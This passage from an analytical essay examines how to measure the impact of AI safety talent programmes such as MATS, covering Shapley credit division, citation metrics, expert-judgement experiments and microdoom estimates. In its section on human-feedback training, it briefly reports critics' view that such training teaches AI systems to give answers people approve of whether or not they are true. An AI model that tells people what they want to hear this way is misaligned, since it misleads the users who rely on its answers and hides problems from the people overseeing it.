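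Good candidates may add posts even if they don't start organisations, because funders and employers in a young field may not create a job until somebody suitable turns up. If 100 more qualified people led to 30 more posts, the field would grow by 30 researchers, and the other 70 would compete for existing posts. There is no public estimate of the ratio of new posts to new candidates in AI safety, although it may matter as much as the conversion rate.

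### Sharing credit for a career

If a course, a camp and a fellowship were each necessary for someone to become a researcher, and each programme's estimate includes that person, the estimates add up to three researchers instead of one. A careers adviser and their later employer could also count them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each programme's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the programmes could join. Three programmes can join in six orders. The researcher appears only when the last one joins, and each programme is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

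The shares are unequal when the programmes contribute differently. Suppose a course alone gives someone a 20% chance of becoming a researcher, a fellowship alone gives 40%, and both together give 80%. The course adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. The fellowship adds 40 or 60, for an average of 50. Their shares add up to the full 80. If each programme instead claimed what would be lost without it, they would claim 40 and 60, or 100 in total.

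When programmes can replace one another, their individual counterfactual impacts add up to less than their combined impact. If either of two fellowships would have been enough to produce a result, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

Dividing credit equally solves the accounting problem but can lead to bad funding decisions. Suppose a researcher is worth $150,000 to a funder, and the three necessary programmes cost $10,000, $10,000 and $100,000 for each researcher they produce together. The programmes are worth funding because their total cost is $120,000. But equal division credits each with $50,000, which makes the expensive one look like a waste. Closing it would save the funder $100,000 but lose a researcher worth $150,000.

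Giving each programme full credit can be just as misleading. If three programmes each cost $60,000 and each claimed the same $150,000 benefit, each would look cost-effective, but together they would cost $180,000. Dividing the credit equally would expose that problem. A funder should value a programme by what would be lost without it only if the other programmes will continue regardless. A funder that pays for all three should compare their total cost with their total benefit. Coefficient Giving may often be in this second position, since Żurek believes that it provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety.

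The Shapley value is also hard to calculate. It requires an estimate for every combination of programmes, which means 16 for someone who went through BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and nobody has good data even for one. The shares also depend on who is counted as a contributor. If the employer and the researcher count as necessary contributors alongside the course, camp and fellowship, each programme's share falls from a third to a fifth.

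### Point scores for career changes

Some organisations divide the credit by judgement instead. Impact Academy, which ran a programme called the Future Academy, scores how much it expects each fellow's career to contribute before and after the programme, then multiplies the change by its own share of the influence. In its example, an imaginary fellow starts at 2 points because she may have an impactful career but is unlikely to choose a priority path. She finishes at 10. The fellow and the staff attribute 10% of the change to the programme:

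(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

This is more modest than claiming all 8 points, and it allows for other influences on the fellow. But if the fellow and staff had settled on 30%, the score would have been 2.4, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which percentage was right. If the programme was necessary for the change, its counterfactual effect was all 8 points, however many other influences there were. The percentages that different programmes claim also need not add up to 100 unless somebody asks the fellow to divide a single total between them.

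The change in score can mislead because both scores are forecasts. Staff may rate a fellow more highly after three months only because they know her better. The imaginary fellow gets her 10 points while she is still applying for a junior job. If she doesn't get one, or displaces someone just as good, the programme may have added no research, but its score will still be 0.8.

80,000 Hours has also used measures that adjust career changes for their expected impact. Impact Academy had the impression that 80,000 Hours credits itself with relatively few significant changes, after finding that many people had changed their plans for other reasons. This approach accounts for what those people would have done anyway, but not for who would otherwise have filled their jobs.

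## Citations as a measure of research impact

Point scores depend on the judgement of the staff who award them. Citations are an obvious alternative because they come from researchers outside the programme and anyone can look them up. MATS advertises its fellows' citation totals, and the Center for AI Safety has suggested that highly cited work might be a better measure than QARYs for evaluating research labs. One defence of the role weights in the QARY model also relies partly on citations.

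### What a citation records

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. It shows that the later authors thought the work worth mentioning, but not why. They may have built on it, used it as background or set out to refute it.

A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that cite it, and a researcher's count is usually the sum over all their papers. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone with five papers that have 50, 12, 4, 3 and 0 citations has a total of 69 and an h-index of 3. If the first paper had 500 citations, the total would rise to 519 but the h-index would still be 3.

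Researchers in some fields cite far more than in others, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Field normalisation adjusts for both:

normalised citations = a paper's citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

A paper with 30 citations in a field where the average is 10 scores 3, and so does a paper with 6 citations where the average is 2.

Most papers receive fewer citations than the average, however, because a few receive a large share of the total. Traag (2025), in *Science of science*, concluded from a review of the literature that citations roughly follow a log-normal distribution. If the distribution has the spread that one of the reviewed studies found within a field and year, about 28% of papers reach the average, and the most-cited tenth receive about 44% of all citations.

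### The argument for a tenfold role weight

The defence of the QARY model's tenfold gap between research scientists and PhD students is that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average student, so a factor of ten may be too low.

The defence compares scientists with PhD students at graduation, but the weight of 0.1 applies to students during their PhD. In the model, the average graduate is worth about 0.67 of a scientist, so a tenfold gap at graduation would contradict the model.

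Even for current students, the argument needs more than a gap in citations. The gap must also reflect the value of an hour's work in each role, and not the length of people's careers, their co-authors or their ability. A tenfold gap probably does exist, but seniority alone could produce it. A scientist has had more years in which to write papers, and the older papers have had more time to collect citations. Suppose everyone publishes r papers a year and each paper gains c citations a year. After T years:

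total citations = ∫₀ᵀ r × c × (T − t) dt = r × c × T² ÷ 2

If a scientist ten years into research and a student three years in do equally good work, and each publishes two papers a year that each gain five citations a year, the scientist has 500 citations and the student has 45. The ratio is about 11 to 1. It equals (10 ÷ 3)², whatever publication and citation rates the two share. Dividing each total by years of research narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since the scientist still has 50 citations per year of research and the student 15.

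Real careers are less regular. New papers take time to attract citations, and older ones eventually attract fewer. Researchers also tend to publish faster as their careers progress. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. Their cumulative number of papers grew roughly as T^1.55 for those whose most-cited paper had few citations and as T^2.05 for those whose most-cited paper had many. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions.

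| How papers and citations arrive | Citations after 10 years ÷ citations after 3 years |
|---|---|
| Both at a constant rate | 11 |
| No citations in a paper's first year | 20 |
| No citations after a paper's fifth year | 8 |
| Output speeds up as for low-impact physicists | 22 |
| Output speeds up as for high-impact physicists | 39 |

In the last two rows, part of the gap is real because the scientist writes more papers a year than the student. But the QARY model already has a separate factor for productivity, so including this difference in the role weight would count it twice.

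The physicists' papers did not improve with seniority, at least as measured by citations. Sinatra and colleagues counted each paper's citations ten years after publication, so early and late papers had the same amount of time to collect them. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Average citations per paper rose during the most successful careers, but growing output was enough to explain this.

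A tenfold gap in citation totals is about what we should expect if a scientist's hour were worth the same as a student's, so the gap is very weak evidence that their hours differ in value. A scientist's hour could still be worth more, since scientists may choose better problems or waste less time, and there may have been good reasons for the model's factor of ten.

### Survivors, co-authors and mentors

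Scientists are also the people who stayed in research. Suppose one of ten PhD students does work worth five times as much as each of the others'. If only that student becomes a scientist, the scientist will look 3.6 times as good as the average student (5 ÷ 1.4), even though the post didn't improve the student's work. A programme that moved one of the other nine into a scientist's post would not get that gain. The QARY model has a separate factor for ability too, so the role weight shouldn't include this difference either.

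Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their data. They drew their 2,887 physicists from a database of nearly 237,000 and required at least ten papers with no gap of more than five years between them, so people who left early are missing. They also found that physicists whose first ten papers had more citations were slightly more likely to stay in academia.

Co-authorship widens the gap. Suppose a scientist supervises five students and co-authors the one paper each of them writes a year, so that the scientist publishes five papers a year and each student publishes one. If the scientist has been publishing for ten years and the students for three, the same arithmetic gives the scientist 56 times as many citations as a student. Splitting the credit for each paper equally between its two authors doesn't change this ratio, because the scientist then gets 2.5 papers a year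 and each student gets half a paper.

Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with a method that divides credit unequally among co-authors, and their main findings held. This is somewhat reassuring about citation records as a whole, but it doesn't show what a supervisor adds to a student's paper.

The supervisor may add a lot. If each of the five students would have written only half a paper a year alone, the supervision produces 2.5 extra papers a year. If the supervision takes one day a week, an hour of it is worth much more than an hour of a student's time, and a weight of 10 could be too low for a scientist who spends much of the week supervising. But the citation record would look the same if the supervisor had contributed little besides a name. Setting the role weight would require evidence of what students produce with and without supervision, which citation totals don't provide.

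### Whether better papers collect more citations

The largest test comes from the UK's national research assessment, in which more than 1,000 experts scored academic work for originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores of 87,739 journal articles with their field-normalised citations. The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was weakest in the arts and humanities and reached 0.57 in chemistry. In mathematical sciences it was 0.35, which leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in scores unexplained.

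Even a very high citation count did not guarantee quality. In every subject area, at least one of the 25 most-cited articles did not get the top score. In most areas, an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to miss it.

The experts' scores are an imperfect measure. Each assessor had to score about 370 pieces of work in about a year. In 11 areas, assessors could look at citation data when they disagreed, which may have raised the correlation in those areas. Researchers also chose their own best work to submit, so the study contains few weak papers.

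Evidence from machine learning is less encouraging. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the 2014 NeurIPS conference. As its programme chairs, they had sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees' scores correlated at 0.55, and each committee would have accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

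Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations. The correlation was 0.05 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

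The near-zero correlation for accepted papers probably understates the relationship. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes it to a restricted range. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Noise in the scores also weakens the correlation. Since two committees' scores correlated at only 0.55, a standard correction for noise would raise the correlation for rejected papers from 0.22 to about 0.30, which is still modest.

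A low correlation also doesn't show whether the reviewers or the citations were wrong. Nobody can observe quality directly, so each study compares one imperfect measure with another, which Traag calls the fundamental problem of research evaluation. Some of the NeurIPS results suggest that reviewers and citing authors respond to different things. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better (0.25) than either their scores or their answers (0.16) when asked directly whether a paper might have a major impact. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

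Citations may also track only part of what makes research good. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, argued that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but found no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. A later study, *Citation metrics covary with researchers' assessments of the quality of their works*, found some evidence that they do. Researchers rated their own papers, and their ratings for soundness, novelty, scientific importance and societal impact all rose with citations. The relationship was strongest for scientific importance, but even that was not very strong. The researchers may have known their papers' citation counts, which could have influenced their ratings.

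### How much luck is in one paper

A single paper says little about the person who wrote it. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations after ten years as the product of two numbers:

citations = Q × p

Q is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant throughout a career, while p is the luck of each project and follows the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance between physicists was 0.21 and the variance from luck was 0.93, so differences between physicists accounted for about 18% of the variation in how many citations a paper received.

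Luck averages out over more papers. By the same figures, differences between people would account for about 82% of the variation in scientists' averages over 20 papers. Sinatra and colleagues found that their error in estimating Q fell below 10% at about the same number of papers. In their data, Q was also better than total citations or the h-index at identifying Nobel laureates.

Q isn't much use for evaluating a recent fellow, because one or two papers are too few to separate ability from luck and Q relies on citations ten years after publication. The model also comes from physicists with careers of at least 20 years, and nobody knows whether the proportions of ability and luck are similar in AI safety. Cortes and Lawrence give a similar warning about counting papers at top conferences, since a different committee might easily have rejected an early-career researcher's only paper.

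Citation totals for a whole programme are more informative than a single fellow's record. Thelwall and colleagues point out that citations become a better guide to quality when averaged over many articles, although some fields need far more articles than others. But averaging doesn't remove biases that affect all the articles in the same direction, and AI safety has several of these.

### What citations miss in AI safety

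Citation databases don't cover much of the field's work. MATS alumni most often published on LessWrong, and a forum post can change what people work on without appearing in a reference list. For example, Marius Hobbhahn published several pieces there during his fellowship and then co-founded Apollo Research. Founding an organisation doesn't raise anyone's citation count until its staff publish papers.

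Work inside AI companies may never become public. A fellow who spends two years improving a company's safeguards could have no citations from that period, while one who stays at a university and writes four papers might have 100. A programme whose alumni took jobs like the first fellow's would therefore rank lower on citations, even if their work did more for safety.

Citations also take time to accumulate, which makes older and newer cohorts hard to compare. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS reports that fellows whose latest cohort was 5.0 had an average of 41.7 citations each, compared with 33.0 for cohort 6.0 and 2.2 for cohort 9.0. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had published anything. This gap doesn't show that the programme got worse, because, as MATS notes, cohort 9.0 had had about six months to publish and cohort 6.0 about two years.

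Early citations may also measure something different from later ones. *Citations (2016)* argues that short-term citations are a currency at the research front, where claims are often transitory, while long-term citations can show that an idea has become established knowledge. Early totals tend to correlate with later totals, but partly because the later totals include the early ones. Even if a paper's citations each year were completely random, its three-year total would have a correlation of 0.77 with its five-year total (√(3 ÷ 5)).

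A topic's popularity can affect citation counts as much as a paper's merit. Traag reviews evidence that papers in fast-growing fields attract more citations, which gives researchers a reason to enter a new field early. If 1,000 papers a year appear on one topic and 5% of them cite a particular method, that method gains 50 citations a year. Another method might be essential to a topic with only 40 papers a year and gain just 20 citations, even if half of those papers cite it.

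Field normalisation can correct for this only if the evaluator chooses the right field. A paper on hidden backdoors with 60 citations might score 3 against machine learning as a whole and 1 against other papers on backdoors. The narrower comparison removes the advantage of a popular topic, along with any credit for choosing an important one. A funder who cares about the topic would have to add its value separately, as the QARY model does with relevance.

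### Citations to work of disputed value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest case. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from an AI system. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the original system to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The early papers on it have thousands of citations, and the method helped turn language models into useful chatbots such as ChatGPT.

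People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this helped. Defenders of the method say it made systems more likely to do what users want, gave researchers practical experience of training with human oversight, and provided a basis for later safety techniques. Critics reply that it made language models much easier to sell, which attracted money and sped up the development of more dangerous systems. Some also think it teaches systems to give answers people approve of, whether or not they are true, which makes remaining problems harder to see.

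Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. If AI companies would have found an equally good method a few months later, the safety researchers neither sped up progress much nor contributed much. If the researchers brought the method forward by several years, the possible benefit and harm are both larger. People then have to judge whether the extra experience with oversight was worth the faster progress.

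Citations can't settle whether the method helped or harmed safety, because they show how much people used or discussed the work, not whether the result was good. Suppose the method's effect on safety is worth either +100 or −100. A funder who thinks there is a 60% chance that it helped gets an expected value of +20, and one who puts the chance at 45% gets −10. If more citations suggested that the method was ten times as influential, and both funders scaled their estimates to match, the two values would become +200 and −100, which would make the disagreement more important but wouldn't help resolve it.

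MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, features a project with the Anthropic Fellows programme that tested whether AI agents could exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. The agents produced exploits that would have been worth $4.6 million. The researchers wanted to show why people should adopt AI for defence, but a citation from someone improving attacks would count as much as one from someone improving defences. MATS's earlier survey also found three alumni working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. If an evaluator simply totals alumni citations, these alumni's papers will raise the total too.

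### How programmes use the totals

The recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and gives MATS an "org h-index" of 37. By its autumn 2026 recruitment, MATS's home page listed over 527 researchers and more than 200 papers.

The earlier figures come to about 17 citations per fellow and 49 per paper. An h-index of 37 means that 37 papers, roughly a quarter of the total, have at least 37 citations each. Other researchers are therefore citing the fellows' work, but the figures don't measure how many of the papers the mentors would have written with other collaborators, or what the fellows would have published elsewhere.

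Citation totals also can't fall. If MATS closed tomorrow, its total would keep rising for years. The seniority calculation applies to programmes as well as people. At constant rates, a programme that has run for ten years will have about 11 times as many citations as an equally good one that has run for three, and the gap is wider if cohorts grow.

MATS has also used its publication tracker to test how well application data predict who will publish afterwards. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its models rank the one who published higher about three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. The samples were small and MATS tested the models on the same fellows it had used to build them, so it expects the models to do worse with new applicants. In the two most recent cohorts it studied, the best predictor was the applicant's existing publication record. Some of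 what fellows publish was therefore predictable before the programme began, so if a total credits all of it to MATS, a good deal of that total is due to which applicants MATS selected.

### Comparing admitted and rejected applicants

Citations are much more useful in a near-miss study, because anyone can look them up for both admitted and rejected applicants. A survey would be a poor substitute. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 replies, is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and rejected applicants have even less reason to reply. If each lookup took ten minutes (an invented figure), tracing 400 applicants would take only about 67 hours.

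Such a comparison largely avoids several of the problems above. Applicants from the same round have had the same amount of time since the decision. If the evaluator counts only papers published after the decision, earlier success won't inflate either group's citation total. Counting each paper's citations over the same period, such as its first two years, keeps a group from gaining an advantage by publishing earlier.

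The evaluator also has to decide how to treat rare, very high citation counts. Suppose each group has 50 people, and everybody has 10 citations except for one fellow who has 2,000. The averages are about 50 for the fellows and 10 for the near misses. If the evaluator averages the logarithms instead and converts back, the figures are about 11 and 10. Using logarithms is more sensible if the 2,000 citations were mostly luck. But if the programme exists to produce a few exceptional researchers, as one ML4Good organiser argued, it hides most of the benefit. Publishing both results would let readers see how much the comparison depends on one person.

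Some biases would remain. A fellowship may attract citations by making its fellows better known, even if their research is no better. Traag cites evidence that a department's prestige increases early citations, especially to weaker work, and that a paper's venue may itself affect how often people cite it. Mentors could also steer fellows towards popular topics. Near misses who go straight into jobs at AI companies might publish little and look like failures. An evaluator could reduce these problems by recording people's jobs and research topics alongside their citations, and by asking experts to read a sample of the work without knowing who had been admitted.

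Another advantage of studying past applicants is that nobody was trying to do well in the study. Once funders reward a measure, people may pursue it at the expense of what it was meant to capture. Traag describes evidence that Italian researchers cited themselves more after citations began to count towards promotion. The effects of such rules are hard to establish, though. An early study found that Australian researchers published more in low-impact journals after a change in funding rules, but a later one concluded that their output and its impact had increased. AI safety programmes could respond to such incentives more easily than a national university system, since they choose their fellows and mentors. If grants depended on citations, the simplest way for a programme to get more citations would be to admit people who had already published and assign them popular topics.

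## Expert judgement and estimates of risk reduced

Experts can assess work that citation counts miss, and they can judge whether a heavily cited paper did any good. The QARY weights already rest on such judgements, and a few small experiments have tested how consistent these judgements are.

### Comparing research works

A paper's value is hard to estimate because it has no obvious unit. Moss (2022) points out in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that asking how much better one work is than another makes the question more concrete.

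In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers from the effective altruism movement compare the value of 15 works, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app that showed two works at a time, and entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere then set the value of one paper at 1 and calculated the value of each other work by multiplying the answers along every chain of comparisons linking it to that paper. If three chains gave a work values of 60, 20 and 25, he took their geometric mean, about 31.

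The judges ranked the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about how much they differed in value. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable work to be worth about 126,000 times the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Gavin Leech's ratio was about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). One commenter defended gaps of this size by comparing a wiki stub with the book *Superintelligence*. By the commenter's estimate, the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points, which already comes to 11 orders of magnitude.

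These differences would matter to a funder even if everyone agreed on the ranking. If the 15 works were evenly spaced on each judge's scale, each work would be worth about 2.3 times the next one down for Moorhouse, and about 8 times for Leech. Moorhouse would then prefer a programme that produced three works as good as the second-ranked one to a programme that produced a single work as good as the top-ranked one. Leech would strongly prefer the programme that produced the single work.

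The judges also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work 33 times as valuable as another when he compared them directly, but multiplying his ratios along a chain of comparisons gave 400. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly was, but one of his ratios was 10 by one chain and 50,000 by another.

Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined answers to build a unit of research value, but the results made him sceptical that the answers were close to the truth. More time might have helped, and some judges weren't sure what "value" meant. One judge commented afterwards that the impact of research often depends on something very specific, such as whether a particular funder made a better decision because of a report. Judges are unlikely to discover that in an hour with an app.

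### Comparing grants

In a follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six people to value nine grants and let them talk to each other. The grants had been made four years earlier, so some of the results were known. At least four of the six had also judged the research works in the earlier experiment, so the two experiments don't provide 12 independent opinions.

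Five of the judges valued the grants by two methods. In the first, they used the app. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. With each method, they gave a range for each grant that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. A judge's two ranges for the same grant should be similar, but in 19 of 45 cases they didn't overlap. The most consistent judge's ranges overlapped for eight of the nine grants, and the least consistent judge's for three.

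About a month later, most of the judges discussed the grants for an hour, and all six gave new estimates. This time their ranges mostly overlapped. All six ranges overlapped for a grant to GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance then at Oxford. However, one of them ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100, so it would have overlapped with almost any other range.

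Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, because group pressure could also have produced it, and suggests comparing the results with those of a separate group. The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in total. He estimates that evaluating every grant in effective altruism this way would take 0.5 to 2 full-time staff. However, he would use such quick comparisons only for low-level decisions.

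### Agreement among AI safety researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran a similar check in *TASTE*, using research proposals instead of grants. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers assigned to each. The four first scored alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements in those pairs and revised their scores. The pairs didn't confer with each other, so one pair's preferences could be compared with those of researchers who hadn't taken part in its discussion.

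A researcher and an outsider agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only where researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. When a strongly confident researcher also scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, outsiders agreed 83% of the time, but there were fewer than 20 such comparisons.

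Discussion therefore did little in general to bring people's judgements closer to those of colleagues outside the room, which makes the convergence among Sempere's judges less reassuring. Recordings of the discussions partly explain why. Baig and colleagues attribute 37% of the disagreements to misreadings, confusing text, doubts about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt, or ignorance of earlier work. More careful preparation could fix many of these. But another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, and careful experts can disagree about these for years.

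The proposals all came from the same model, so they may have been harder to tell apart than the finished work of a fellowship cohort. Some of the judges were also working outside their specialities. Even so, a programme that asks experts to rate its fellows' research should use several judges, record how confident they are, and ignore small differences in score. AI models aren't yet a good substitute for expert judges. On a set of clear-cut pairs, the best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

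### Rating junior researchers

Selection committees have to judge people before there is much work to read. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes a small exercise in which an anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

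The average change in rating was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The people who had seemed most promising mostly kept the same rating or fell slightly, while those with low ratings tended to rise and varied more. The two who now ranked highest had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A standard deviation of 1.37 is large for ratings that mostly fell between 5 and 8. The post doesn't report the standard deviation of either set of ratings, but assuming both were 1.1, the correlation between the two sets would be only about 0.2, and the rater's first impressions would have been a poor guide to their later opinion.

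Both sets of ratings came from one person, so they can show that first impressions are sometimes badly wrong, but not how often other people's are. The rater also reconstructed the earlier ratings from memory, and gave these limits as a reason not to take the result too seriously. Hindsight could have made the two sets more similar. Some of the changes probably reflect people improving rather than errors of judgement. The average change of almost zero is also weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who is too generous to junior researchers could be equally generous both times.

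LawrenceC wrote the post to persuade people not to give up after a rejection, and the other personal accounts in it come from researchers who succeeded after setbacks. The post has no accounts from people who were rejected and never succeeded, so it can't show how informative a rejection is.

Noise of this size matters less when comparing groups. With 50 fellows and 50 narrowly rejected applicants, random errors with a standard deviation of 1.37 would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 0.27 points. This holds only if the raters don't know who got in.

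### Signs of use

Evaluators can also look for evidence that somebody used the research or that the researchers gained influence. Sempere used such evidence when he tried to estimate directly how much GovAI lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). He assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then build it. He also assumed that, in that case, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He chose that increase mostly because Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind.

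Sempere's published estimate was 8.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but the inputs multiply to 16.2. A second version, which used ranges instead of single numbers, gave 52 basis points, although those ranges appear to multiply to about 5. These discrepancies matter less than the uncertainty in his guess about Dafoe's influence, which he thought could reasonably be less than a tenth as large. One reader found the estimate too optimistic and objected that it ignored field-building, which the reader considered GovAI's main route to impact. A job title also doesn't show whether its holder displaced another candidate.

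Adoption by an AI developer is stronger evidence than a citation, since the developer had to spend money and engineering time on the method. But companies have the most reason to adopt safety research that also improves their products, so counting adoptions would favour methods like human feedback, whose value for safety is disputed. It would also miss work on systems that don't exist yet, methods that companies keep secret, and developers' decisions not to do something because of a warning from researchers.

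New organisations are easy to count, and the money they raise shows that a funder took them seriously. However, the funder may be the same foundation that paid for the talent programme, and then its grant isn't independent evidence that the programme worked. A count also gives an organisation that closes after a year as much weight as one that becomes important to the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks counts of placements, papers and organisations are useful, but accepts that it is very hard to see what would have happened otherwise.

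### From a career to risk reduced

Some people have gone further and estimated how much one career lowers the risk of catastrophe. The most detailed recent attempt comes from a first-year university student deciding between AI safety and entrepreneurship. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, expresses the answer as the donation to GiveWell's recommended charities that would do as much good. (GiveWell is an evaluator that estimates how cheaply global health charities save lives.) The calculation combines these inputs:

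| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A forecast wrongly attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Relative fall in that risk per doubling of all safety research | 5% | A forum comment that suggested 5–10% |
| Research the newcomer adds | 1.7 adjusted years, to a total of 15,000 | 3.6 working years before AGI, with junior years counting for less |
| Share of the work that is additional | 30% | The author's judgement |
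| People at stake | 90 billion | Everyone alive, plus half of expected future births |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

The parts fit together roughly like this:

value of a career = chance of catastrophe × relative fall in risk from the newcomer's work × share that is additional × people at stake × cost of saving a life

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, that lowers the risk by about 8 parts in a million. Multiplying this by the 0.75%, the 30% and the 90 billion gives about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million, whereas the published total is $13.6 million. In a later comment, Hazem gives the fall in risk as 7% per doubling, which would raise the product to about $9.3 million, still below the published total.

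Matching $13.6 million of impact takes more than $13.6 million in donations, because donations also lose value if AGI arrives soon. AI might end poverty anyway, or a catastrophe might kill the people the donations saved. After allowing for this, Hazem concludes that a donor would need to give an average of $5.1 million a year until AGI.

In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate of the risk was 25%, not 0.75%. Correcting only this figure would raise the career's value to about $450 million. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and could not trace the wrong figure. A note now says that other numbers are probably wrong too, and that the post is endorsed only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member, however, thought the other default inputs looked reasonable.

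An earlier attempt, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (Jurkovic, 2023), used a different unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. It offered three models, which Jurkovic calls "extremely naive and simple". One assumes that expanding the field from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, with each extra person reducing it equally, so each averts about 10 microdooms.

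Another assumes diminishing returns, with an ideal workforce of 100,000 people who would together cut the risk by 20 points. The published result of 49 microdooms for one more career fits this formula, where n is the number of people in the field:

risk reduced = 20 points × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

That formula implies that the 350 people already in the field had cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 people could achieve. This is a very large effect for such a small field, and Jurkovic offers no evidence for it. The estimated benefit of one more career also falls quickly as the field grows, to about 16 microdooms with 1,100 people, which is Hazem's count. A reply to the 2023 post similarly argued that expected growth in the field should lower the estimate.

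The remaining model assumes that the 350 people together cut the risk by 10 points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31. These are average contributions by people already in the field, so they don't show what a newcomer would add.

### The assumed effect of the field

Converting the estimates to the same unit makes their differences easier to see.

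| Model | What it assumes about the field | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 calculation as published | 5–7% relative fall per doubling of research, from a risk of 0.75% | 0.04 |
| 2026 calculation with the corrected forecast | The same, from a risk of 25% | 1.3 |
| 2023 linear model | 9,650 more people cut the risk by 10 points | 10 |
| 2023 diminishing returns | 100,000 people cut the risk by 20 points | 49 |
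| 2023 unequal contributions | 350 people have cut the risk by 10 points | 286 (average) |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 7,000, and each depends largely on what its author assumed about the effect of the whole field. If 9,650 extra people would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, the linear model's result would fall from 10 microdooms to 0.1. The chance of catastrophe made the biggest difference in the 2026 calculation, but forecasters have at least tried to estimate it. Nobody has measured how much doubling research lowers the risk, and Hazem says this input deserves the least confidence.

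Doubling AI safety staff might not lower the risk at all. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the 2026 calculation, thought its biggest omission was the possibility of harm. Like the critics of human feedback, he believes that much past safety research sped up AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the field's methods, replied that the hard part is making one's impact positive. In response to Dickens, Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that doubling the staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%. If the chance of a benefit were 55%, the expected reduction would be 1%, and if it were below 50%, the expected value of the career would be negative.

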